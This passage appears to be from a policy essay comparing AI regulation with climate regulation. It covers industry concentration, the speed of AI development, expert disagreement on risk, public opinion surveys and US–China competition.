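The best reason to expect AI policy to go better than climate policy is that only a few companies can train a frontier model, while billions of people burn fossil fuels. Inspectors could visit every leading developer within a few weeks, and no household would have to change its car or heating. The contrast is weaker if AI developers are compared with the producers of fossil fuels instead of the users. In 2014 Richard Heede traced 63 percent of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since the eighteenth century to 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement, and governments knew where to find them too. A small number of rich companies is easy to regulate but also well placed to resist regulation. The number of companies able to build a model of any given ability will grow as costs fall, so the advantage of having few to regulate is greatest now.

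AI also develops much faster than climate change. In a 2023 paper on managing AI risks, Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and more than twenty colleagues observed that the world had taken decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that decades could be too long for AI. This speed is bad for legislation, because a rule may be out of date before it takes effect, but it also makes it less important that rules last. A limit on emissions has to last for generations, while a rule that governed AI training through a few dangerous years might achieve most of its purpose before the next change of government. Deudney's worry that public alarm fades matters less over such a short period.

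The short timescale also means advocates can soon be proved wrong. Climate scientists made forecasts for 2050 or 2100, but Amodei's 2023 warning to senators about biological attacks was for 2025 or 2026, so those senators can already check what happened. A warning that comes true will persuade people quickly, but opponents will find it easy to dismiss the next warning if this one fails.

Fossil fuels and AI both bring large benefits, but fossil fuels have substitutes. Solar panels produce the same electricity as coal plants, and replacing coal also makes the air cleaner. Slowing AI offers few such gains and might delay new treatments, so people who want faster development can also argue from public health. That argument counts against broad limits on AI but much less against safety tests, since a model can pass a test and still help find a drug. In the Annenberg survey, 57 percent of Democrats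 and the same share of Republicans expected AI to help medical research. But only 18 percent of respondents expected AI's overall effect on the country to be positive, while 39 percent expected it to be negative.

Experts agree far less about AI risk than about the cause of climate change. A 2013 review found that about 97 percent of the climate papers that took a position on the cause of warming attributed it to people. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a one-in-ten chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. That is a large share but far from a consensus, and opinion may have shifted since.

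The lack of expert consensus on AI risk probably matters most in agencies and courts. EPA could base its endangerment finding on assessments that nearly all climate scientists accepted, but a regulator who wanted to limit AI training because of loss of control would have no assessment with such wide support. The lack of consensus may matter less for public opinion. Republicans turned away from climate policy despite near-unanimity among scientists, and most Americans want AI kept under human control even though experts disagree about the risk.

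China comes up in both debates, but the incentives differ. Every ton of carbon dioxide that Americans don't emit reduces warming a little, whatever China does. If only American companies slow AI development, the danger from Chinese models remains and China may take the lead, so restraint by one country is much harder to defend than it was for climate. But an AI agreement might be easier to reach, because at first it would need only the United States and China, while a climate treaty needs most of the world.

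Competition with China also seems to matter more to officials than to voters. In the September survey, slightly fewer than half of adults gave it high priority, compared with eight in ten for human control. Trump cites China as his reason for not slowing down. If he changed his mind and made an agreement, Republicans would hear the case for restraint from their own leader, which never happened with the Kyoto or Paris climate agreements.
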